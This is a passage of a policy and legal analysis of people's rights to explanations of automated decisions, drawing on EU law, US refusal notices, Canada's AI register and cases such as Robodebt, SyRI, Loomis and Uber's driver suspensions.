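None of these duties obliges an organisation to publish its model, and none guarantees that a wrong decision will change.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those that are solely automated, so a credit agency could once argue that it only calculated a score, and the lender could argue that its staff made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the CJEU ruled that an agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it to make, carry out or end a contract. People can therefore claim their rights from the agency that produced the score, even if a different company refused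 them.

A lender may still fall outside Article 22 if its staff actually weigh a score against other evidence. The Directive should help the lender's customers more, because it applies whenever a credit check involves any automated processing.

### Whether the AI Act's delay moves Article 86

In July 2026, the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay affects Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define which systems count as high-risk, set requirements for them, and impose obligations on the companies that make and use them. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of their place in regulated products.

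Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not affect it. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), published before the delay, gave consumers the same date for Article 86.

Even so, the delay may mean that Article 86 covers no AI systems until December 2027. The right concerns "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, and that Article 6(3) exempts some systems in the listed areas but nobody can apply the exemption until Article 6 applies.

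A rejected job applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems, and that an employer doesn't need technical standards to explain its decision. She could add that the legislators listed the sections they wanted to postpone and left Article 86 out. None of the amending law's 47 recitals mentions Article 86. Both readings are plausible, and a court may have to choose between them.

The amended Article 111(2) could matter for longer. If a high-risk system was on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a company starts using a CV-sorting program in November 2027 and nobody ever redesigns it, Article 111(2), read literally, would let the company refuse requests for an explanation under Article 86 indefinitely. A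 firm that bought the same unchanged program in 2029 might be able to do so too, because the grace period covers every unit of a type and model already on the market. However, the related recital mostly concerns the obligations of companies that make AI systems, so a court might not extend the grace period to the duty to explain a decision.

Article 86 will probably matter little for loans, even though the European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as a high-risk use. Under its third paragraph, Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on the algorithmic society, argues similarly that Article 86 is relevant only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

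That leaves decisions in which a person has the final word, such as many hiring decisions. Suppose a program ranks 400 CVs and a recruiter reads the top 50. The candidate ranked 200th has a good argument under the GDPR, since no human looked at her application. The candidate ranked 30th has a weaker one because the recruiter read her CV before rejecting it, but Article 86 of the AI Act could entitle her to find out what part the ranking played.

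BEUC, the European consumer organisation that called for this right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would be a sensible reading, but the AI Act's wording supports it less well than the GDPR's does. Article 22 of the GDPR includes a right to contest certain decisions, so a court can ask whether an explanation is good enough for that purpose, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act includes no right to contest a decision. People can complain to a regulator under Article 85, but a regulator that finds a breach of the Act has not decided that the candidate should have got an interview.

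### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer, called CK in the judgment, went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

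Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, so CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, to make the company comply. The city refused because it considered that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

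CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out what the company should hand over. The judges thought only an expert could answer that, so they appointed one. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data used to calculate the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert said Dun & Bradstreet would also have to provide a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

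Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that her credit was very good, but in its actual profiling it had rated her as too unreliable to pay 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the information the company gave her was false, and in 2022 it asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

The Court answered on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure worked and of its result in their case. It reasoned that people need the information mainly to express their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. The organisation must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own.

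The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states the test more simply. The person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

If a company believes that the information includes trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule.

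The Court had already raised concerns about opaque systems in a 2022 case, *Ligue des droits humains*. It recognised there that AI can make the reasoning behind a decision impossible to trace, and so deprive people of their right to an effective remedy. Górski notes this earlier case, citing a study of case law by Metikos and Ausloos, *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (2024).

### A short explanation and a way to check it

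The ruling partly accepts the objection that an open model needs an expert to interpret it. A company can't comply just by sending a formula, because most people couldn't use it. But the Court made the company responsible for explaining its own procedure in terms that affected people can follow, rather than concluding that they need experts.

The loan applicant's lender could do this in a few lines by telling her that it used an annual income of 30,000 euros, one missed payment and debts of 12,000 euros, that she scored 33 and needed 50, and that an income of 64,000 euros would have been enough if nothing else had changed. If she has never missed a payment, she would notice the mistake at once because the letter lists her data, even if she didn't understand the rest. The lender might also be able to include its formula, since the Court objected to complex formulas and this one is a single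 line.

A short explanation can also be false, and CK's case shows how hard this is to detect. She had a clue because she was told her credit standing was good, which did not fit with the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a false explanation that matched the refusal, she would probably have had no reason to doubt it. Detecting that kind of error requires the formula, the values and perhaps other people's scores, which is roughly what the Vienna expert asked for.

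The Court's arrangement deals with this fairly well. The affected person gets an explanation she can read, while a court or regulator can examine material that the company wants to keep from her. But that examination helps only people who get as far as a court or regulator. More than five years after CK won a final judgment, she was still waiting to learn what it obliged Dun & Bradstreet to tell her. Even then, the CJEU returned her dispute to the court in Vienna without deciding it.

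The Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to comply with the law. This is a different problem from an explanation that meets every requirement but is useless. Establishing the failure also took a body with power over the company, and the City of Vienna considered the same information sufficient. All these proceedings were about information, and even if CK had received a perfect explanation, she would still have had to use it to contest the assessment.

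### Refusal letters that comply and don't help

American refusal notices show the other problem more clearly. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), these notices should help people discover discrimination, spot decisions based on wrong data, and learn how to get approved in future. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the text of the rules and the purposes of the legislation also require a notice to reflect the real basis of the model's decision. They report that the federal regulator issued guidance on these notices in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, but the underlying regulation still applies.

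Suppose the lender tells the loan applicant it refused her because of "too many recent credit inquiries". Its formula doesn't use inquiries, so the notice breaks the law. A notice listing low income, a missed payment and high debt would be complete and accurate, because these are the only factors in the formula and each lowered her score compared with the average applicant.

It may still not help her get a loan, for example if she can raise her income to 40,000 euros at most and can't remove the missed payment because it really happened.

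| What she changes | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her income to 40,000 euros | 38 | Refused |
| Pays off all her debt | 45 | Refused |
| Does both | 50 | Approved |

She would have to address two of the reasons in the notice to pass, but she can't learn from it which two or how much she would have to improve on each. If she could earn no more than 38,000 euros, addressing both would still leave her one point short, and she would receive the same notice.

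*Feature Responsiveness Scores* calls this problem "reasons without recourse". Companies commonly list the inputs that a feature attribution method ranks as most important, but changing an important input may not lead to approval. In the paper's tests on consumer finance, standard methods highlighted some inputs that people cannot change and others that they can change without affecting the decision. Arunkumar V similarly found that when language models explained benefit refusals, addressing a true reason often would not have reversed the refusal.

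The tests covered methods for choosing reasons, not letters that lenders had actually sent. They show how a lender can produce unhelpful notices, but not how many customers receive them. An audit would have to combine real notices with the lender's model and the applicants' records, then check whether acting on the reasons would have worked. A regulator could demand all of this, but an applicant could supply only her letter.

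The paper's proposed remedy is to highlight features that would help someone get the result she wants, and to flag predictions that are difficult or impossible to change. This would clearly help people planning another application. But a lender should give such advice as well as the actual reasons for a decision. A letter that only advised an applicant about her debt could hide age discrimination and break the rule against leaving out a principal reason.

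A notice that offers no way forward may still serve the purpose of American law. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, a main aim of Congress was to educate consumers. Congress's examples of useful reasons included a short time living in the area, a recent change of job, and finances that were already overstretched. A consumer can only wait for her time in an area to lengthen, but she may still benefit from knowing that this was the reason. The paper describes such explanations as less precise than counterfactuals because they come from the law rather than from computer science.

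The notices also do little to help people find mistakes, because a phrase such as "missed payment" does not identify the payment. The test in the Dun & Bradstreet case is better in this respect, since it requires a company to make clear which of a person's data it used. Regulation B would be more useful to people with errors in their files if lenders had to print the figure behind each reason, such as "debt equal to 40% of your income". A lay reader could check that figure, and printing it would take up hardly any more space.

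### Canada's register of AI systems

Refusal letters and access requests concern one person's case, but some governments also publish registers that describe the AI systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to do so, and Canada released its first register for the whole federal government in November 2025.

Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in the Canadian register, which come from 42 departments and agencies. Entries include details such as what a system does, who uses it, who built it, what data it uses, and what results the department reports or expects. The researchers counted the answers to the standard questions and read the descriptions to see what they revealed about the technology, the surrounding procedures and the judgement staff have to exercise.

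| What the register shows | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Mainly for government employees | 86.3% |
| Still in development | 44% |
| Already in production | 39% |
| Use personal information | 21.4% |
| Do not specify their data practices | 24.4% |

Many of the systems in the register translate, search or summarise documents for staff, and these don't need an appeal process. The entries that matter most to affected people are probably among the roughly 90 for systems that use personal information, or the 100 or so that don't specify data practices. Departments left this basic question blank for one system in four, which makes it hard to identify the entries that deserve attention.

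Das and colleagues found that descriptions of the systems that do affect people concentrated on technical capabilities and efficiency, and rarely covered how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Some entries acknowledged uncertainty by calling a system a pilot or an experiment, but many did not mention errors or limitations, even for systems that classify or summarise information. One entry describes software that verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met", but does not discuss how a poor image or a new type of fraud could cause errors.

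The border agency's Fuzzy Search system, or SSAName3, flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues report that the register contains almost nothing about how officers review the system's flags, so an officer might be free to ignore a flag or might be required to carry out a check. A traveller who suspected that the system had confused him with someone else could learn from the register that the system exists, but not how much it influenced the officer who stopped him.

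The government's stated reasons for the register help to explain these choices. It presented AI as a way to make public services more efficient, and expected the register to reduce duplication and help departments find better ways to work. A name, a supplier and a short description are useful to a manager who wants to know whether another department has already bought a translation tool. Das and colleagues also use this information to show that Microsoft supplied 46 of the systems, far more than most other vendors. The register is therefore of some use to researchers, journalists and managers, even if it doesn't help an applicant who has been refused.

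### Missing entries and missing assessments

A register can also leave out a system that matters to people. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, the immigration department's spreadsheet tool, under that name, though they say it may appear under another description. If the department is right that Chinook is not AI, an AI register can omit it without breaking any rule, despite lawyers' complaints about it. Inclusion depends on a system's technology rather than its effect on people.

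Canada's directive on automated decisions requires federal agencies that deploy automated decision systems to complete an impact assessment. Das and colleagues found few completed assessments mentioned in the register. They also cite a study of 303 automated tools, only 4% of which (about 12) had a publicly available government assessment. Some of this shortfall is probably due to agencies failing to comply, but 4% is not a compliance rate, because some of the tools may not make or support the kind of decision the directive covers. To calculate that rate, an auditor would first have to work out how many of the 303 tools needed an assessment.

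Das and colleagues looked for particular things, and another team might judge the gaps differently. One researcher did the first round of coding and the team settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not calculate how consistently different people would code the same entries. They also studied only the register's text, and a department may train its staff thoroughly without mentioning it there. Still, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether undisclosed training had taken place.

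The study examined the register's contents, so it cannot show whether ordinary people consult it. Visitor numbers would not show this either, because many visitors might be civil servants, suppliers or academics. Better evidence would be appeals or complaints that cite an entry, or interviews with refused applicants about whether they had heard of the register. Das and colleagues argue that scrutiny should start with registers and continue beyond them. A simple test would be to add to each relevant entry the name of an office that can review the system's decisions, then count how many people contact it.

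The EU is building a public database of high-risk systems under the AI Act. A company whose system falls within a listed area can conclude that it is not high-risk, but must still register it. The 2026 amendments reduced the information required in these entries. The EU said it wanted to make registration simpler and more proportionate, and still described registration as crucial for public accountability. The company must also document why it thinks the system is not high-risk, and national authorities can ask to see that assessment. A person affected by the system can look up the entry, but if she doubts the company's reasoning, she will have to persuade an authority to ask for the assessment.

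## Court cases, inquiries and withdrawn systems

Unlike the experiments and interviews, court cases and official inquiries record whether anyone succeeded in changing a real decision about benefits, jobs or prison sentences. A single case can prove that something is possible, such as a harmful system staying in use long after the public understands it. But cases cannot show how often this happens, because most people who suffer a wrong decision never sue.

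A court rules only on the claims in front of it, while an official inquiry can question far more people about what went wrong. However, an inquiry's recommendations are not binding, whereas a court can order a government to pay.

### Robodebt and dividing by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a calculation that people can understand without expert knowledge. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they couldn't.

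Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had A$1,000 of unreported income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. She might then have to find payslips from years earlier, because the department reviewed income from as far back as 2010–11.

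The department started a pilot in April 2015. By the end of 2016, critics were publicly attacking the averaging as inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The department did not stop using averages as the sole basis for a debt until November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method broke social security law.

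The public knew about the averaging for nearly three years before it ended, but did not know that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it might be inconsistent with the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that a senior official did not mention this advice at a meeting with the Ombudsman's staff. The Ombudsman later received the advice with a false explanation that the plan had since changed. Publishing all of the system's code would not have revealed the legal advice or how officials handled it.

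Some people won their cases. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish its first-instance decisions, and the department kept using averages against everyone else. The Royal Commission later recommended publishing first-instance decisions that settle an important point of law. The commission also lists the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner among the safeguards that failed to hinder the scheme, in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

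A lawsuit by Deanna Amato, represented by Victoria Legal Aid, got further. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was invalid, and the Federal Court declared it invalid. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that it settled with victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020. The government also reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, according to APRA (2024), Australia's banking regulator.

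Officials faced fewer consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which in 2026 cleared four of corrupt conduct and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission referred neither for prosecution, because their key admissions to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

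Robodebt's critics saw its flaw quickly, which counts against the objection that a simple model needs an expert. The case is strong evidence for the other objection. Publicity led to a pause and an investigation, but officials misled the forum it reached. The Royal Commission recommended that automated government decisions come with a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation, and rules that independent experts can examine. It also suggested a body with power to audit these decisions. The path to review and the auditor would probably have mattered most, because outsiders had already worked out what was wrong with the calculation.

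### Experts in Idaho and Houston

The claimants in *K.W. v. Armstrong* needed experts as well as a court. Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities who live at home an annual budget for their care. In 2011 many of these budgets fell sharply. The state had calculated them with a new formula, which it refused to disclose because it considered it a trade secret. Several people sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, and a federal court made the state disclose the formula.

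The claimants' experts could read the formula, but the most serious fault they found was in the records used to build it. Richard Eppink, the ACLU's lawyer, later said that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records before fitting the formula because they contained errors or gaps. Publishing the formula without the records would not have revealed this. In 2016 the court ruled that Idaho's method of setting budgets violated the participants' right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The state then agreed in a settlement to develop a new method.

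The experts showed that the formula was unreliable, but this did not establish what any one person's budget should have been. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a similar gap between a faulty model and a wrong decision. The gap mattered less here because the court could act on the method as a whole. Courts had also ordered Idaho to restore earlier budgets until it sent people proper notices, so participants got some relief before anyone had worked out the right figures.

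Houston's school district rated teachers with SAS software that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and used the ratings in dismissal decisions. The teachers did not get as far as proving that a score was wrong. Their expert testified that without SAS's equations, source code and decision rules, the scores would remain a black box that nobody could challenge. The district conceded that teachers could not independently verify their scores.

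Even a proven error would have been hard to fix. The district had told teachers that it could not correct a single score in isolation, because the software calculated all the scores together. Changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which was expensive and could change everyone else's score.

In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial but dismissed their other claims. The judge reasoned that a public employer that cannot use a secret algorithm fairly should stop using it for employment decisions, and that making SAS publish its secrets was not the solution. The district settled that October, without anyone having established whether the scores were accurate, and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

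### Two secret models, two results

A Dutch court took a similar approach to SyRI, a government system for detecting possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. SyRI linked files from different public bodies and could use 17 categories of data, including people's work, housing and tax records. When it flagged someone, the authorities could keep a "risk report" on that person for two years, and the law did not require them to inform the person. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains the ruling that ended the system.

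The government told the court that SyRI used "a simple decision tree" and no self-learning technology. It described a points system much like the lender's, in which each risk indicator added points and a total above a cut-off produced a possible hit. But it would not disclose the indicators, saying that people might change their behaviour to avoid them. The judges said they could not check whether the tree was simple or how the government had built it.

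They therefore could not tell whether the system discriminated. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would link people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background. The court also found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. It was concerned, too, that no independent body reviewed in advance whether a project needed all the data it used. For these reasons together, the court concluded that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life.

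The court declared the relevant legislation not binding but refused to order the government to disclose the model. According to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights organisations, the court also did not order the government to destroy data already collected, and the government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal. Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that other Dutch authorities then began reviewing their own systems. The fund supports litigation of this kind, so it has an interest in presenting the case as influential.

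A court stopped SyRI, a system that no outsider had been able to examine. Civil society groups and a trade union won the case, but the court found the claims of the two individuals who had joined them inadmissible. People whom SyRI had wrongly flagged did not learn from the judgment that they had been.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence after the judge had referred to the defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool with a secret formula. The defendant, Eric Loomis, argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the company calculated it. The court responded that he could check the inputs, which were his own answers and his criminal record. It also held that judges must not let the score determine a sentence and must receive written warnings about its limitations.

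Neither court could examine the model in its case. In The Hague, the government had to justify interfering with people's privacy, so withholding information about the model hurt its case. In Wisconsin, Loomis had to show that the sentencing was unfair, which was harder because he could not see how the model worked. A loan applicant with no access to a model may therefore do better if the law makes the lender prove that it acted properly.

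### An interpretable model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid SyRI's problems. Its Smart Check system was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, the city deliberately chose an interpretable model. It used an explainable boosting machine, a type of generalized additive model that let staff see how each of its 15 inputs affected the result. The model did not use gender or nationality.

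The city tested it for bias anyway, and found that an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. Developers reweighted the training data, which largely removed the difference. But when the city tried the system on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The journalists also report that it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

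Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project from an early stage. Its members objected to treating applicants as suspects, and making the model clearer did not address that objection. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, ended the pilot after seeing the results.

Testing what the model did was more useful here than being able to read it. Nobody found the new bias by reading the curves, just as Chang and colleagues could not settle from their equally readable models whether there was racial bias in Florida. The city dropped the system partly because its own elected official was willing to do so and to publish the failure. Courts and regulators cannot count on that elsewhere, since a private lender with the same results might not have disclosed them.

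### Uber's drivers

The drivers who complained about Uber did not need to understand its software. In 2020, a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to CNIL, France's data protection regulator. CNIL's Dutch counterpart led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026) describes the case.

The Dutch authority found that Uber had blocked drivers' accounts without any human involvement when it suspected fraud or when customers gave drivers poor ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an official summary from October 2026, reports 171 complainants and incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about automated decisions. Blocked drivers lost their income from Uber,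 some permanently.

Sterling, who saw the decision of 17 August, reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fine of almost 825 million euros is the second largest under the GDPR. Uber has ended the practices but has appealed the decision. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews.

That dispute is about whether a person really made the decision. An investigator could settle it with access to staff and records, but not with a SHAP chart of the fraud model. European regulators' guidelines, which Rijo (2026) quotes in *Explaining automated decision-making*, require more than "a token review". In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied a similar standard in a separate case brought by British and Portuguese drivers. It found that Uber's human involvement in some dismissals for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic, and ordered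 the company to give the drivers more information.

A fine does not compensate the drivers, and the finding that Uber broke the law does not show which of them were wrongly accused. A driver still needs the evidence against her to clear her name.

### Who obtained the information and who could act

| Case | Who obtained information about the system | Who could interpret it | Forum that acted | What followed |
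|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The public knew the method, but officials hid the legal doubts | Critics, lawyers and tribunal members | Federal Court | Refunds and cancelled debts |
| *K.W. v. Armstrong* | The claimants' lawyers, through the court | Their experts | Federal court in Idaho | Restored budgets and a new method |
| Houston teachers | The teachers' lawyers, in part | Nobody on the teachers' side could verify a score | Federal court in Texas | A settlement limiting use of the scores |
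| SyRI | Nobody outside the government | Nobody outside the government | The Hague District Court | The system ended |
| *State v. Loomis* | The defendant saw his score and answers | Nobody in court could check the formula | Wisconsin Supreme Court | Warnings for judges, but the sentence stood |
| Smart Check | The city | City staff and outside advisers | City government | The pilot ended |
| Uber | The Dutch regulator | The regulator | The regulator | A fine, now under appeal |

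Nobody in these cases got a decision reversed by reading a published explanation and writing back to the organisation. Such cases may exist, but they would seldom reach a court or a newspaper. The table also includes more victories than a typical set of complaints would. It does show that a forum can act without a full explanation if it has the power to demand one, or to hold the lack of one against the organisation.

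### Stewart's 168 cases

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, looked for a general pattern in 168 disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, mostly American, including lawsuits, regulators' actions and official inquiries. Stewart recorded whether the people challenging a system had access to evidence, and whether they won. A win could be a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

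| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with some access to evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without it won 1 of 11. That one case was a mass lockout of benefit claimants in California, which the state reversed after a public outcry. The quality of the organisation's explanation seemed to make no difference. In four cases, challengers received a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and they lost all four.

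Stewart describes two gates that a challenge has to pass, first getting evidence and then having a law under which the defendant can be liable. Six American lawsuits against online platforms failed at the second gate despite what Stewart codes as full access. Stewart attributes this to Section 230, a law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post.

The distinction is useful, but these six cases are poor evidence for it. Courts dismissed all six before discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents. The plaintiffs knew roughly what the recommendation systems did, but had not examined their inner workings. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the US Supreme Court based its decision on the limits of an anti-terrorism law and did not rule on Section 230. Where immunity applies, the second gate may come first, because immunity can end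 a case before anyone sees the evidence.

### Why the winners had evidence

Stewart says the 93% and 9% figures do not show that access causes success, and lists several other explanations. The most important is that strong cases may win access because they are strong. For example, if judges threw out 40 weak claims before discovery and the remaining 60 strong claims all succeeded, everyone with access would win and everyone without it would lose, even if the evidence never changed a judge's mind.

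The definition of partial access adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart coded challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised people over 50, and as having no access if they claimed only that the system was biased. But a specific claim is also more likely to win. Two people with identical refusal letters could be coded differently because one had a better lawyer.

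This matters because more than half of the resolved cases with access are in the partial row. Excluding all the partial-access cases would still leave 45 wins in 51 cases with full access, against 1 in 11 with none. But the full-access row also has problems. It includes SyRI, although the government withheld the model from the court. It also includes regulators' actions over hidden delivery fees at Grubhub and misrepresented tips at DoorDash, where it is hard to find an algorithmic decision about anybody.

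Stewart did all the coding alone. He recoded 50 cases two weeks later and reached the same result on access in 47 of them, which shows consistency but not that another researcher would agree. The paper's figures also conflict. It discusses cases involving Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as examples of challengers who lost despite having access, but its appendix lists all three as having none. The appendix contains 38 cases without access, while the table gives 28. The pattern remains despite these errors, because in the appendix challengers succeeded in 94 of 101 cases with access and 1 of 14 without.

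The meaning of this pattern is less clear. Government agencies had access in all 34 of their resolved cases, but they can usually choose which companies to pursue and compel them to produce documents, so access may partly reflect a party's power. Three of the defeats without access were claims by Uber and Lyft drivers that failed because the drivers' contracts sent disputes to private arbitration, so more evidence would not have helped them in court.

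The cases support the narrower conclusion that challengers who won usually had evidence to show a forum besides the organisation's own explanation. This fits the earlier argument that wrong data or overlooked facts can overturn a refusal, since an explanation may not reveal either.

### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes giving people a way to collect evidence without suing. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see how the score changed, without seeing the model itself. Huang and Grote suggest something similar, but Stewart specifies what should follow from the results.

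In Stewart's example, an employer's software scores Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, at 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. She changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, and scores 0.71. Because the change would turn her rejection into a pass, she has grounds for an appeal. Someone whose ranking moved by more than 15 percentile points would also have grounds. The employer would not have to hire Maria, but it would have to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. If it had deleted the version of the model that rejected her, the adjudicator would presume in her favour.

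Companies worry that applicants would use such tests to game their systems. Stewart replies that 50 queries are too few to reconstruct a complicated model, and that American civil rights groups have long tested landlords by sending matched pairs of applicants. A company could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, so regulators would need to run unannounced checks.

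The comparison with housing also reveals a weakness, because trained testers usually do that work, and Stewart accepts that most people would need similar help to choose what to vary. The proposal includes publicly funded testing services and a standard set of automatic tests with a plain-language report. That would be much easier for Maria than designing her own experiment, but it would need funding.

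The right would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. Loomis could have learned how far each of his answers moved his score. Houston's teachers would have had trouble using it, because each score depended on everyone else's data. In Idaho, testing the formula would not have uncovered the discarded records. People whom SyRI flagged would not have known there was anything to test, so they would first have needed a right to be told.

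The refused loan applicant can already test the lender's formula because it is public. She would still need to see her file, and someone would need the power to make the lender correct it and reconsider her application.
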